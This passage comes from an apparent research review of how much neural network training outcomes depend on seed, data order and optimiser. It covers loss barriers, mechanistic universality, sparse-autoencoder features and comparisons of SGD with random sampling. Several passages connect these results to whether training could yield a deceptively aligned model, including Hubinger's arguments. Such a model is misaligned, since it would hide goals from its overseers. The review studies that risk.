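1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations of every hidden unit.
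2. Within one layer, measure how similar each unit of the first network is to each unit of the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. This is a standard assignment problem, which a computer can solve exactly.
4. Reorder the second network's units to follow the pairing. Each unit's incoming weights move with it, and the next layer's weights change places to match, so the function stays the same.
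5. Do the same for the other layers, then measure the barrier again.

The other algorithm needs no inputs. It looks for the reordering P that brings the two sets of parameters as close together as possible. Reordering does not change the length of θ₂, so

‖θ₁ − Pθ₂‖² = ‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖² − 2 θ₁·Pθ₂

and the closest arrangement is the one with the largest dot product θ₁·Pθ₂. The best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers next to it. The algorithm therefore goes through the layers again and again until nothing changes, and it can stop at an arrangement that is not the best overall.

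Matching often works on independently trained image classifiers. Yao and colleagues write that it can make the straight path between them nearly free of barriers. They also cite a 2025 study by Tran and colleagues that applied the idea to mixture-of-experts networks, in which only some parts of the network process each input. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier results more cautiously, as reducing barriers "to some degree".

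A barrier can remain after matching for several reasons. The algorithm may have missed a better ordering, so the remaining barrier is only an upper bound on the lowest one possible. Averaging can also shrink the signals in the blended network, because the average of two independent weights, each with variance v, has variance v/2. Networks with batch normalisation also store statistics of their activations, which researchers must recompute for every blend.

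Transformers, the architecture of most language models, pose a further problem because reordering is only one of their symmetries. An attention layer compares two positions with activations x and y by computing the score

xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

Replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every attention score unchanged because the two changes cancel. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function even when no reordering of their units makes their parameters match.

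If Entezari's hypothesis holds for a network, all its runs reach the same basin, apart from differences in how their hidden units are ordered, so the basin is settled before training begins. This is close to claim (a), that all runs reach essentially the same model, but weaker, because networks in the same basin can classify individual images differently.

### Forking one run

Straight paths also appear, without any reordering, between runs that share the beginning of training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random image distortions. They counted the finished copies as connected if the highest error on the straight line between them was less than 2 percentage points above their mean error.

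When the fork came before the first training step, error on the path between the copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. Later forks lowered this barrier and eventually removed it. The table shows how late the fork had to be for the copies to be connected on test images.

| Network | Images | Fork | Share of training | Test error at fork | Final test error |
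|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

The time at which the barrier disappears depends on which images one uses to measure it. On the training images, the barrier disappeared later for ResNet-50 and was still present for Inception-v3 at the latest fork tested.

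Frankle and colleagues tested whether later forks lower the barriers only because the copies have less time to drift apart. They trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the fork, restarting the learning-rate schedule, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs. For both networks, copies forked just late enough to be connected also ended more than half as far apart as a network travels in its entire training.

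So an ordinary image classifier's basin is settled early in training, well before the network is accurate, but its individual predictions are not settled by then. Frankle and colleagues also counted the images that the two finished copies classified differently, and for full-sized networks they found no relation between this count and the height of the barrier. Copies separated by a barrier that reached the error rate of random guessing disagreed about roughly as many images as copies with no barrier. This agrees with Summers and Dinneen's results for runs that separated partway through training.

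The result was different for networks from which Frankle and colleagues had pruned most of the weights. As the barrier between copies of a pruned ResNet-20 disappeared, the number of test images they disagreed on fell from about 1,100 to about 350, while their error rate fell only from 11% to 8.5%. A barrier can therefore accompany a difference in predictions, but it isn't reliable evidence of one.

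### One small change at different moments

In a fork experiment, the copies receive different batches at every step after the fork, so the experiment cannot show how large a disturbance is needed or whether it has to continue. To remove this noise, Kwok and colleagues trained a network to some step, copied it, and changed one copy's parameters once, by a chosen amount. They then trained both copies on identical batches with identical image distortions and deterministic arithmetic.

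For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier, as was changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect when made about 125 steps (0.5%) into training, before the learning rate had finished warming up. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier.

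These results show that the point in training at which the basin is settled depends on the size of the disturbance. Even after the ordinary noise of shuffled batches can no longer move a network to a different basin, a larger disturbance, such as a deliberate intervention by a developer, may still do so. The direction of the disturbance also matters. At initialisation, a change in almost any direction led to a barrier. Later in training, a change along the gradient of a training batch was more disruptive than a random change of the same size.

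Kwok and colleagues also varied the training recipe. Slower learning-rate warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network made runs less sensitive, but no combination they tried removed the barriers that followed a change at initialisation. Adam and weight decay made runs more sensitive, although both help erase the influence of the initial scale.

Matching hidden units did not lower the barriers between the copies. Kwok and colleagues infer that the copies had come to differ in function, not just in the order of their units. In support, they found that copies with higher barriers had less similar activations in their final layers. The inference is plausible, especially since copies of one network start with their units aligned, but it depends on a matching algorithm that may miss the best ordering.

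Pretrained networks were generally far more stable than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model may therefore end in different basins.

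### Basins and generalisation in fine-tuned BERT

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks in different basins generalise differently. They used the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, whose scores on HANS varied widely, and trained further sets of models on QQP, where a model judges whether two questions are duplicates, and CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is acceptable English.

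They measured barriers only on ordinary test data from each task. The loss can rise within a larger dip along the line, and a barrier measured only against the endpoints can miss that rise, so they used the largest barrier on any segment of the line, which they call the convexity gap. They then sorted the models into two clusters so that gaps within a cluster tended to be small, and compared how the clusters did on a separate diagnostic set.

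| Task | Diagnostic set | Ordinary score, larger and smaller cluster | Diagnostic score, larger and smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | HANS pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | 84.4%, 83.9% | 30.1%, 9.6% |
| QQP | Questions with their words rearranged | 0.879, 0.872 | 0.436, 0.424 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other linguistics papers | 0.601, 0.600 | 0.537, 0.576 |

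The MNLI scores are accuracies, the QQP scores are F1 (which combines precision and recall), and the CoLA scores are correlations with the correct labels. A perfect F1 score or correlation is 1.

On MNLI, the smaller cluster consisted of 12 bag-of-words models, the best of which scored only about 16% on the HANS pairs. Scores within the larger cluster had a standard deviation of 11 points, so a model's basin only partly predicts its behaviour.

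The clusters may differ simply because one is better trained. On MNLI, the gap between the cluster averages is 2.5 standard deviations on ordinary data and 1.9 on HANS. On QQP, it is 7.0 on ordinary data and 2.4 on the diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues respond that the MNLI clusters overlap less on HANS than on ordinary data, and that their order reverses on another part of HANS. The bag-of-words models tend to do better there because they cannot use a different shortcut that requires recognising phrases. This reversal is hard to explain by general quality. Better training is a more plausible explanation on QQP, where Juneja and colleagues accept that rearranged questions may not capture the real difference between the clusters.

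The CoLA result depends on a single model. Loss barriers separated one of the 48 runs from all the others, and that run had the best diagnostic score. The runs differed only in data order, so order alone was enough to put a model in a different basin.

Juneja and colleagues also measured the QQP clusters at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary moved from the smaller cluster into the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Hebbar and Hubinger had listed this stability of clusters as a separate property, and it may allow researchers to predict a model's generalisation before fine-tuning ends.

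The pattern did not hold for RoBERTa, which shares BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. RoBERTa did better on HANS, and its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but formed no clear clusters. Barriers can therefore exist without dividing models into groups that generalise differently.

### Networks that rely on different cues

The clusters in BERT arose by chance, so Juneja and colleagues had to work out afterwards what distinguished them. Lubana and colleagues instead created a difference deliberately, by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images in a position that indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the boxes learned to rely on them, while networks trained without them had to recognise the object. The researchers could tell which cue a network used by moving the box to a random place, or by keeping the box and replacing the picture behind it.

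Curved paths with low loss joined the two kinds of network, but straight paths did not, even after matching. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that, in general, two solutions must rely on different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. They define mechanisms by the network's behaviour, specifically which changes to the input leave its loss unaffected, and not by its internal circuits.

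They also tested the conjecture by fine-tuning. In one case, they fine-tuned a network on 2,500 images without boxes after training it on images that included boxes 60% of the time. The network still relied on the box. Its accuracy was 75.7% without a box, 98.4% with a correctly placed box, and 23.6% with a randomly placed one. When the box indicated one class and the picture showed another, the network followed the box 83.4% of the time. In related experiments, networks fine-tuned at low or moderate learning rates usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept its reliance on the box, whereas a high learning rate produced a barrier and changed the behaviour.

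Lubana and colleagues then added two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the fine-tuned network and the original, and the other trains the network to represent images similarly with and without boxes. With this method, accuracy with a randomly placed box rose from 23.6% to 73.4%, and the network's predictions followed a misleading box only 8.8% of the time. Both terms were necessary for this result.

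The converse of the conjecture is false, because two networks can be linearly connected and still rely on different cues. Lubana and colleagues point out that this can happen in any system of linear equations with more than one solution. The two-feature model with directly trained weights is such a system. Every pair of weights with w_A + w_B = 1 fits the training example, so there is no barrier between a model that uses only feature A and one that uses only feature B. However, on the input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

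The training loss depends only on a network's outputs on the training inputs. Keeping this loss low along a path keeps those outputs roughly right, but does not constrain the network's outputs on other inputs. Juneja and colleagues found a curved path between two BERT models, one of which relied on word overlap more than the other. Loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along the path, while loss on HANS rose to peaks between the two ends. Checking whether a path preserves a behaviour therefore requires measuring that behaviour along the path.

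### Barriers and the fixed-distribution assumption

Barriers between runs are no evidence against the fixed-distribution assumption. P(f|S) adds up all the parameter settings that compute f, wherever they lie, and implies nothing about the loss between them. In the two-feature model with squared parameters, for instance, gradient flow from normally distributed starting values matches the posterior exactly. Its runs end at random points on the circle, and two runs at an angle φ to each other have a barrier of

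½ sin⁴(φ/2)

Averaged over all angles, this is about 0.19, compared with a loss of 0.5 for a model that outputs zero. The assumption holds perfectly here, but there are still substantial barriers between the runs.

The absence of barriers is not evidence for the assumption either. In the version that trains its weights directly, all perfect fits lie on one straight line, so every solution is linearly connected to every other. If a training schedule uses weight decay for a while and then switches it off, the decay shrinks the difference between w_A and w_B, and nothing later in training restores it. The outputs on (1, 0) therefore cluster more closely around 0.5 than under a schedule that never uses weight decay. The two schedules produce different distributions of functions from the same architecture, data and initialisation, so no single P(f|S) can describe both.

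Fork experiments leave the question open for a similar reason. They show that the state of a ResNet-20 at step 2,000 already determines its basin, but not what set the odds of reaching each basin. The forks would give the same results if the first 2,000 steps led to each basin with exactly its posterior probability. The 88-to-12 split between the MNLI clusters is equally ambiguous, as is any frequency measured across seeds with a single training recipe.

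Juneja and colleagues made a more informative comparison by changing the training schedule. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in two stages, first training only the new classifier layer and then the whole network. This had a large effect on the geometry, shrinking the barriers and removing the strong clustering, but only a small effect on how the models generalised, as measured by the distribution of HANS scores.

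## Inspection of the mechanisms that different runs learn

Test scores and loss barriers do not show how a network computes its answers. Networks from two runs could give the same answers on every test but compute them differently. This matters for safety because a claim about a model's motives, such as that it is deceptively aligned, is a claim about its internals.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a network computes its outputs by studying its parameters and activations. They use "universality" for the idea that separate networks learn the same mechanisms. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of universality. Two networks may compute the same function, follow the same steps, hold the same information in their activations, or contain matching parts. They can match at one of these levels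 and differ at another.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

In modular addition, 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12, as on a clock face. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that they had learned. Both begin by placing each number on a circle. With p for the modulus, k for a whole number and w = 2πk/p, the number a goes to the point

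E_a = (cos wa, sin wa)

The Clock algorithm, which other researchers had found earlier, adds the two angles:

1. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the point at the combined angle, using cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching rule for the sine.
2. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm works inside the circle:

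1. Average the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
2. Find which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. Pairs with the same sum share a line. On a 12-hour face, the midpoints of 1 and 5, of 2 and 4, and of 7 and 11 all lie on one line, and each pair adds up to 6.
3. Use absolute values to treat both ends of the line alike. The score of c is then roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

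The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can perform, while the Pizza uses absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with the whole network it was 100%.

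Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying the strength of attention from zero, where every position gets equal weight, to its normal level. Weak attention led to the Pizza algorithm and strong attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. All the runs in this comparison reached 100% validation accuracy. But only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unanalysed.

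The boundary between Clock and Pizza shows that networks with perfect accuracy can use different algorithms. It is not a case of path dependence, because it depends on attention strength, which is part of the architecture.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined hundreds of trained networks, along with a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong's group had released. They grouped neurons by frequency (the value of k) and studied each group as a whole. In both released networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

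*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of a more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar, but only approximately. Each neuron is active for a set of numbers a fixed step apart, and several frequencies together identify the answer. The number of frequencies needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, but the algorithm does not specify which ones a network uses.

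The released networks still differ measurably. Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients of the output with respect to the two input numbers. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way, was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock. Whether the two networks learned the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm one uses.

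### Permutations and fifty seeds

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, provide a cleaner test of the seed. They trained networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. There are 120 reorderings, or permutations, and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. They concluded that the networks work as follows:

1. Turn each permutation into a matrix, using a scheme in which multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations.
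2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and add up the diagonal. The total is highest for the correct candidate, because the product is then the identity matrix.

Mathematicians call such a scheme a representation. The simplest useful one for this task, the sign representation, assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Others use matrices of size 4×4, 5×5 or 6×6, and a network can combine several representations.

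Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned the sign representation and the standard representation, which is one of the two 4×4 representations. They learned the other 4×4 representation and the two 5×5 ones less often, and they never learned the 6×6 one. Most runs used two representations, but some used more. The networks learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of size. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because all the networks learn solutions from the same family but different runs learn different members of it.

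Matrix size, a static property of a representation, partly predicts how often networks learn it. Networks learned the smallest representations most often, but size cannot explain why they preferred one 4×4 representation to the other. Efficiency cannot explain this preference either, since the less popular representation performs better for a given total size of weights.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up but concluded that the neurons test whether the combined permutation belongs to certain sets, called cosets, such as all the permutations that put object 5 in first place. Enough of these tests identify the answer. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. To check their account, they replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, which should make the tests sharper. Accuracy stayed at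 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. They also argue that most of the original evidence fits both accounts.

Stander and colleagues found cases in which two runs would count as having learned different representations under the matrix account, even though their circuits behaved identically. Some of the variation across the 50 seeds may therefore come from how Chughtai and colleagues classified the circuits. If interpretations can conflict for a network with one hidden layer and a fully known task, comparisons of language models need even more caution.

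### Neurons that recur in language models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the highest correlation obtained with random mixtures of neurons, averaged the differences over the other models, and counted a neuron as universal if its average exceeded 0.5.

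In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters but higher in the small GPT-2, at 4.2%. Many of these neurons responded to something clearly identifiable, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current word, or medical text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is a convention.

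These neurons are rare, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that disabling them significantly raised the loss. The paper followed five GPT-2 runs through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% remain universal at later checkpoints.

The other 95% or more don't necessarily compute different things, because the same information can be spread across neurons in different ways. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, cites evidence that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons involved change considerably. It also cites a finding that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses are in different layers in different seeds.

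Similar models can also develop by different routes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal organisation of four small language models trained with different seeds. The large-scale structure was very similar in all four. But while one structure was forming, a group of tokens split off from the main body in only two of the models, and the paper did not establish why.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally distinct circuits can perform the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Finding different circuits in two runs therefore does not prove that the runs learned different mechanisms. A comparison between runs needs a control that shows how much the discovered circuits vary within a single network.

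### Features and steering vectors

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study features, which are directions in activation space. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation from a few of them.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine PolyPythia runs with 70 million parameters. A dictionary trained on one run failed on the others, and in the later layers its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. McCann then fitted a rotation for each pair of runs at each layer to align one run's activations with the other's as closely as possible. After this rotation, the same dictionary explained 85–99% of the variance.

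This recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because in a smaller model that McCann also studied, a dictionary explained 94–98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same text in both runs. Before rotation, at most 8% of features had activity that correlated above 0.5 between runs. After rotation, 15–51% did, depending on the layer. Rotation thus accounts for much of the mismatch, but at least about half of the features still did not correlate above 0.5.

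McCann also reports that nearly all features in the middle layers had a close match in direction before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the models' activations appear to differ by a random rotation, which should leave the directions almost perpendicular. The close matches may have arisen because the dictionaries started from the same random values and stayed close to them.

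Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, also had different effects when transferred between runs. McCann built three from one run, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. In the other runs, they shifted the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as far as in the original run. These figures don't show whether the shifts were in the intended direction.

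Some mismatch between runs comes from the dictionaries themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with different seeds on a single language model, Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Estimates vary widely with the method. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched between seeds for dictionaries of 512 features and 54.5% for those of 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted two features as a match only if each was the other's closest, and found that under 4% matched. A low match rate between two training runs is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for two dictionaries trained on the same run.

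Subspaces may be more stable across seeds than individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared dictionaries trained with 96 different seeds and found that features which rarely reappear individually still together span much the same subspace each time. The seed seems to affect how a dictionary divides that subspace more than which subspace it covers.

Matched features can still play different roles. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore tests similarity in direction and similarity in effect on the output separately. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

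Some features keep both their meaning and their effect across models. *SharedSAE* (2026) used one dictionary for four language models, and 88 of the 90 features tested were assigned the same concept in all four. These features were selected as candidates for testing, so the figure does not estimate how much the models share overall. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved steering vectors between models with a learned mapping. The transferred vectors could make a model answer in another language, but they worked better for common languages than for rare ones. Similarly, the predictions of PolyPythia runs agreed most on frequent words.

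### Whether representations converge with scale

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such differences should fade as models improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes their Platonic Representation Hypothesis as the claim that models converge on a shared representation of the world's statistical structure, whatever their architecture, task or type of data. The main evidence was that the more capable the models were, the more closely the similarities between inputs in their representations matched. Output probabilities also reconverge faster in larger PolyPythia models, which fits the hypothesis.

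The results depend on the choice of similarity measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. The paper corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, where any agreement is due to chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in similarity with network size then largely disappeared for three measures of overall geometry, but survived for measures of whether models agree on each input's nearest neighbours. The models did not show the same agreement on the distances to those neighbours. For example, two models may both place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "car" but disagree about how much nearer.

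In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) have since questioned the correction. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score. Shi and colleagues show that calibrating this maximum can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so it is still unclear whether that geometry converges.

Convergence of this kind would in any case be weak evidence about the models' motives. In Hubinger's low path dependence argument, aligned and deceptive models need about the same knowledge of the world but differ in their goals, so they could represent mostly the same inputs as similar. A similarity score averaged over ordinary inputs could also easily miss a mechanism that is active only on rare ones.

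### Biases over functions and biases over mechanisms

The posterior P(f|S) gives probabilities for functions. If several mechanisms m compute the same function f, then

P(f|S) = Σ P(m|S)

where the sum covers all the mechanisms that compute f. The total does not reveal how the probability is divided among them.

On the permutation task, any network that gets all 14,400 inputs right computes the same function. Claim (a), that all runs reach essentially the same model, is therefore true of these networks' functions, and P(f|S) cannot distinguish between them. But the representations that Chughtai and colleagues identified varied with the seed, and predicting them requires a bias over mechanisms. That bias could still be static, as in claim (b), if each mechanism's probability were determined by its share of parameter space.

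A difference in mechanism cannot affect what two networks do if they compute the same function on every possible input, but researchers can check only a limited set of inputs. Lubana's image classifiers relied either on the object or on an added box, and both kinds could do well until someone moved the box.

The difference can also matter if training continues, because gradients depend on a network's parameters as well as its outputs. The Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly, but their gradients with respect to the two input numbers have different patterns. Further training on the same examples could therefore change the networks differently, and models that behaved identically before may not afterward.

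Hubinger's simplicity argument is about mechanisms, since it compares models by how much it takes to specify their goals. Because the sampling results of Mingard and colleagues are about functions, using them to support the argument requires assuming that the odds of training producing different mechanisms also match their share of parameter space. Even a perfect match between gradient descent and random sampling at the level of functions would not establish that assumption.

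## Comparisons of gradient descent with random sampling of networks

Under claim (b), runs vary, but static properties of the solutions determine how likely training is to reach each one. In its exact form, the claim is that gradient descent finds each function as often as it appears among randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. Researchers can test this by producing networks both ways and comparing how often each function appears.

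Mingard and colleagues call the sampling probability P_B(f|S), with B for Bayesian. It is the posterior that earlier sections called P(f|S). They define the probability that an optimiser finds f as

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫ P(training ends at f | θ₀, S) p(θ₀) dθ₀

where θ₀ is the initialisation and p(θ₀) is the distribution it comes from. P_B measures how much of parameter space computes f, while P_OPT measures how much of it leads to f once training starts there.

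### A million trained networks

The main experiment used MNIST, with even digits as one class and odd digits as the other. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues trained it a million times and identified the function learned in each run by the labels it gave 100 test images.

Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, because guessing parameters until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long. In a very wide network with random parameters, the outputs on any set of images follow a multivariate normal distribution, and one can calculate its covariances from the architecture. They used routine algebra to condition this distribution on the training labels, then drew a million sets of test labels from the result.

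The two methods agreed closely. Sampling misclassified 1.61% of the test images on average, and SGD 1.88%. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both methods. For the functions compared, P_B and P_OPT typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average P_B over all 2^100 possible functions is about 10^−30. P_B and P_OPT also correlated strongly for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and more weakly for a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar data. On MNIST, the correlation became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

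The match between function probabilities under sampling and SGD is weaker evidence than it seems, even across hundreds of functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, as Jordan later found for CIFAR-10. If image i has error rate p_i, the probability of a function is then roughly the product of p_i over the images it gets wrong and 1 − p_i over the images it gets right. A list of 100 error rates therefore roughly determines the probabilities of all 10^30 functions. If sampling and SGD give similar error rates on each image, their function probabilities will also match.

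The Gaussian process in the main experiment also imposes a stricter condition than the definition of P_B. It treats the labels as target outputs of −1 and 1, whereas the definition requires only that each output have the right sign. It therefore gives little weight to networks that classify the training images correctly by a small margin. With cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues used the looser condition, which they could only approximate, and the match was less close. They think the approximation is probably the cause, but the change of condition could also have contributed.

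They offer a heuristic reason for the agreement. If the volumes of parameter space that compute different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, training should usually reach functions with larger volumes from larger regions. A distortion by a factor of ten is small compared with a range of 10^30. The match should therefore weaken when the prior favours some functions less strongly, and it did when 20% of the training labels were randomised. Sampling then had an average error of 5.8%, compared with 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the probability under sampling but only 24.3% under the optimiser.

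### Batch size and other second-order effects

P_B does not depend on batch size or learning rate, so changing either should not change the odds if claim (b) is exactly true. The table shows the average test error of the MNIST network when Mingard and colleagues trained it with Adam and cross-entropy loss.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
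| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

Networks trained with the largest batches had more than twice the generalisation error of those trained with the smallest, although every network fitted the training data. With squared loss, larger batches generalised better instead. The optimisers Adam and Adagrad produced very similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

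Claim (b) is therefore false as an exact statement about these networks but fairly accurate as an approximation on a logarithmic scale. Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the first-order influence on P_OPT and the optimiser's settings as second-order. The posterior may be enough to explain why networks generalise at all, but whether a fault will appear in 1% or 10% of runs also depends on the optimiser's settings.

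The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent on an extremely wide network with infinitesimal steps, also gave a distribution that differed from those of both SGD and random sampling. SGD found every function that the kernel found, but about a third of SGD's probability was on functions that the kernel never found. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the infinitesimal step size may explain the difference, which would mean that finite steps brought SGD closer to random sampling.

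### What the comparison averages over

Every training run in these experiments used a new initialisation and data order, and P_OPT averages over both. A match between P_OPT and P_B is therefore not evidence for claim (a), that all runs reach essentially the same model.

Every run also shuffled its data at random. None followed a curriculum (a deliberate sequence of examples, such as easy ones first) or trained in several stages on different data, as a language model does. An average over random shuffles doesn't show what one chosen order would do. Whether LeDoux's networks for modular arithmetic generalised depended on the ordering policy, and an experiment like this would have missed that if it had used only one policy.

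The test set also limits the method, because two networks count as the same function if they agree on its 100 images, however much they differ on other inputs. Larger test sets soon become impractical, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of training runs required. The method needs at least ten thousand runs, and even a hundred would be prohibitively expensive for a large language model.

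### The volume hypothesis

A broader dispute concerns average accuracy, which is easier to measure than the probability of each function. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed that solutions that generalise well occupy much more of parameter space than those that don't, so almost any method that fits the training data would probably find a good one. They tested this with methods that use no gradients, including "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

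Other researchers call this the volume hypothesis, though their definitions differ. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define it as the claim that, among networks with no training errors, those with low test error fill a large volume. They contrast this with two papers that focus on the volume of regions with low training loss, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025). The latter argues that adding training data changes which solutions have large volumes, so a solution's volume is fixed only for a given data set.

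If random sampling and SGD differ in average accuracy, they cannot be drawing from the same distribution over functions, so the exact version of claim (b) is false. Equal average accuracy would not establish the claim, because the two methods could still favour different functions.

### Random guesses on sixteen digits

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced Chiang's result to an unusual initialisation, in which Chiang's group drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method. With Chiang's initialisation, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for guess and check. SGD's average rose to 96.3% with a standard initialisation.

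Weights as large as Chiang's give large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny almost as soon as the network gets every training image right. The gradients also become tiny, so training effectively stops while some images are still close to the decision boundary. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the training examples.

The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the larger output. Uniform initialisations at different scales therefore have exactly the same P_B(f|S), yet SGD's accuracy depended heavily on the scale. No posterior over these functions can explain that difference in accuracy. Das and colleagues measured the same kind of lasting dependence on initialisation in larger networks.

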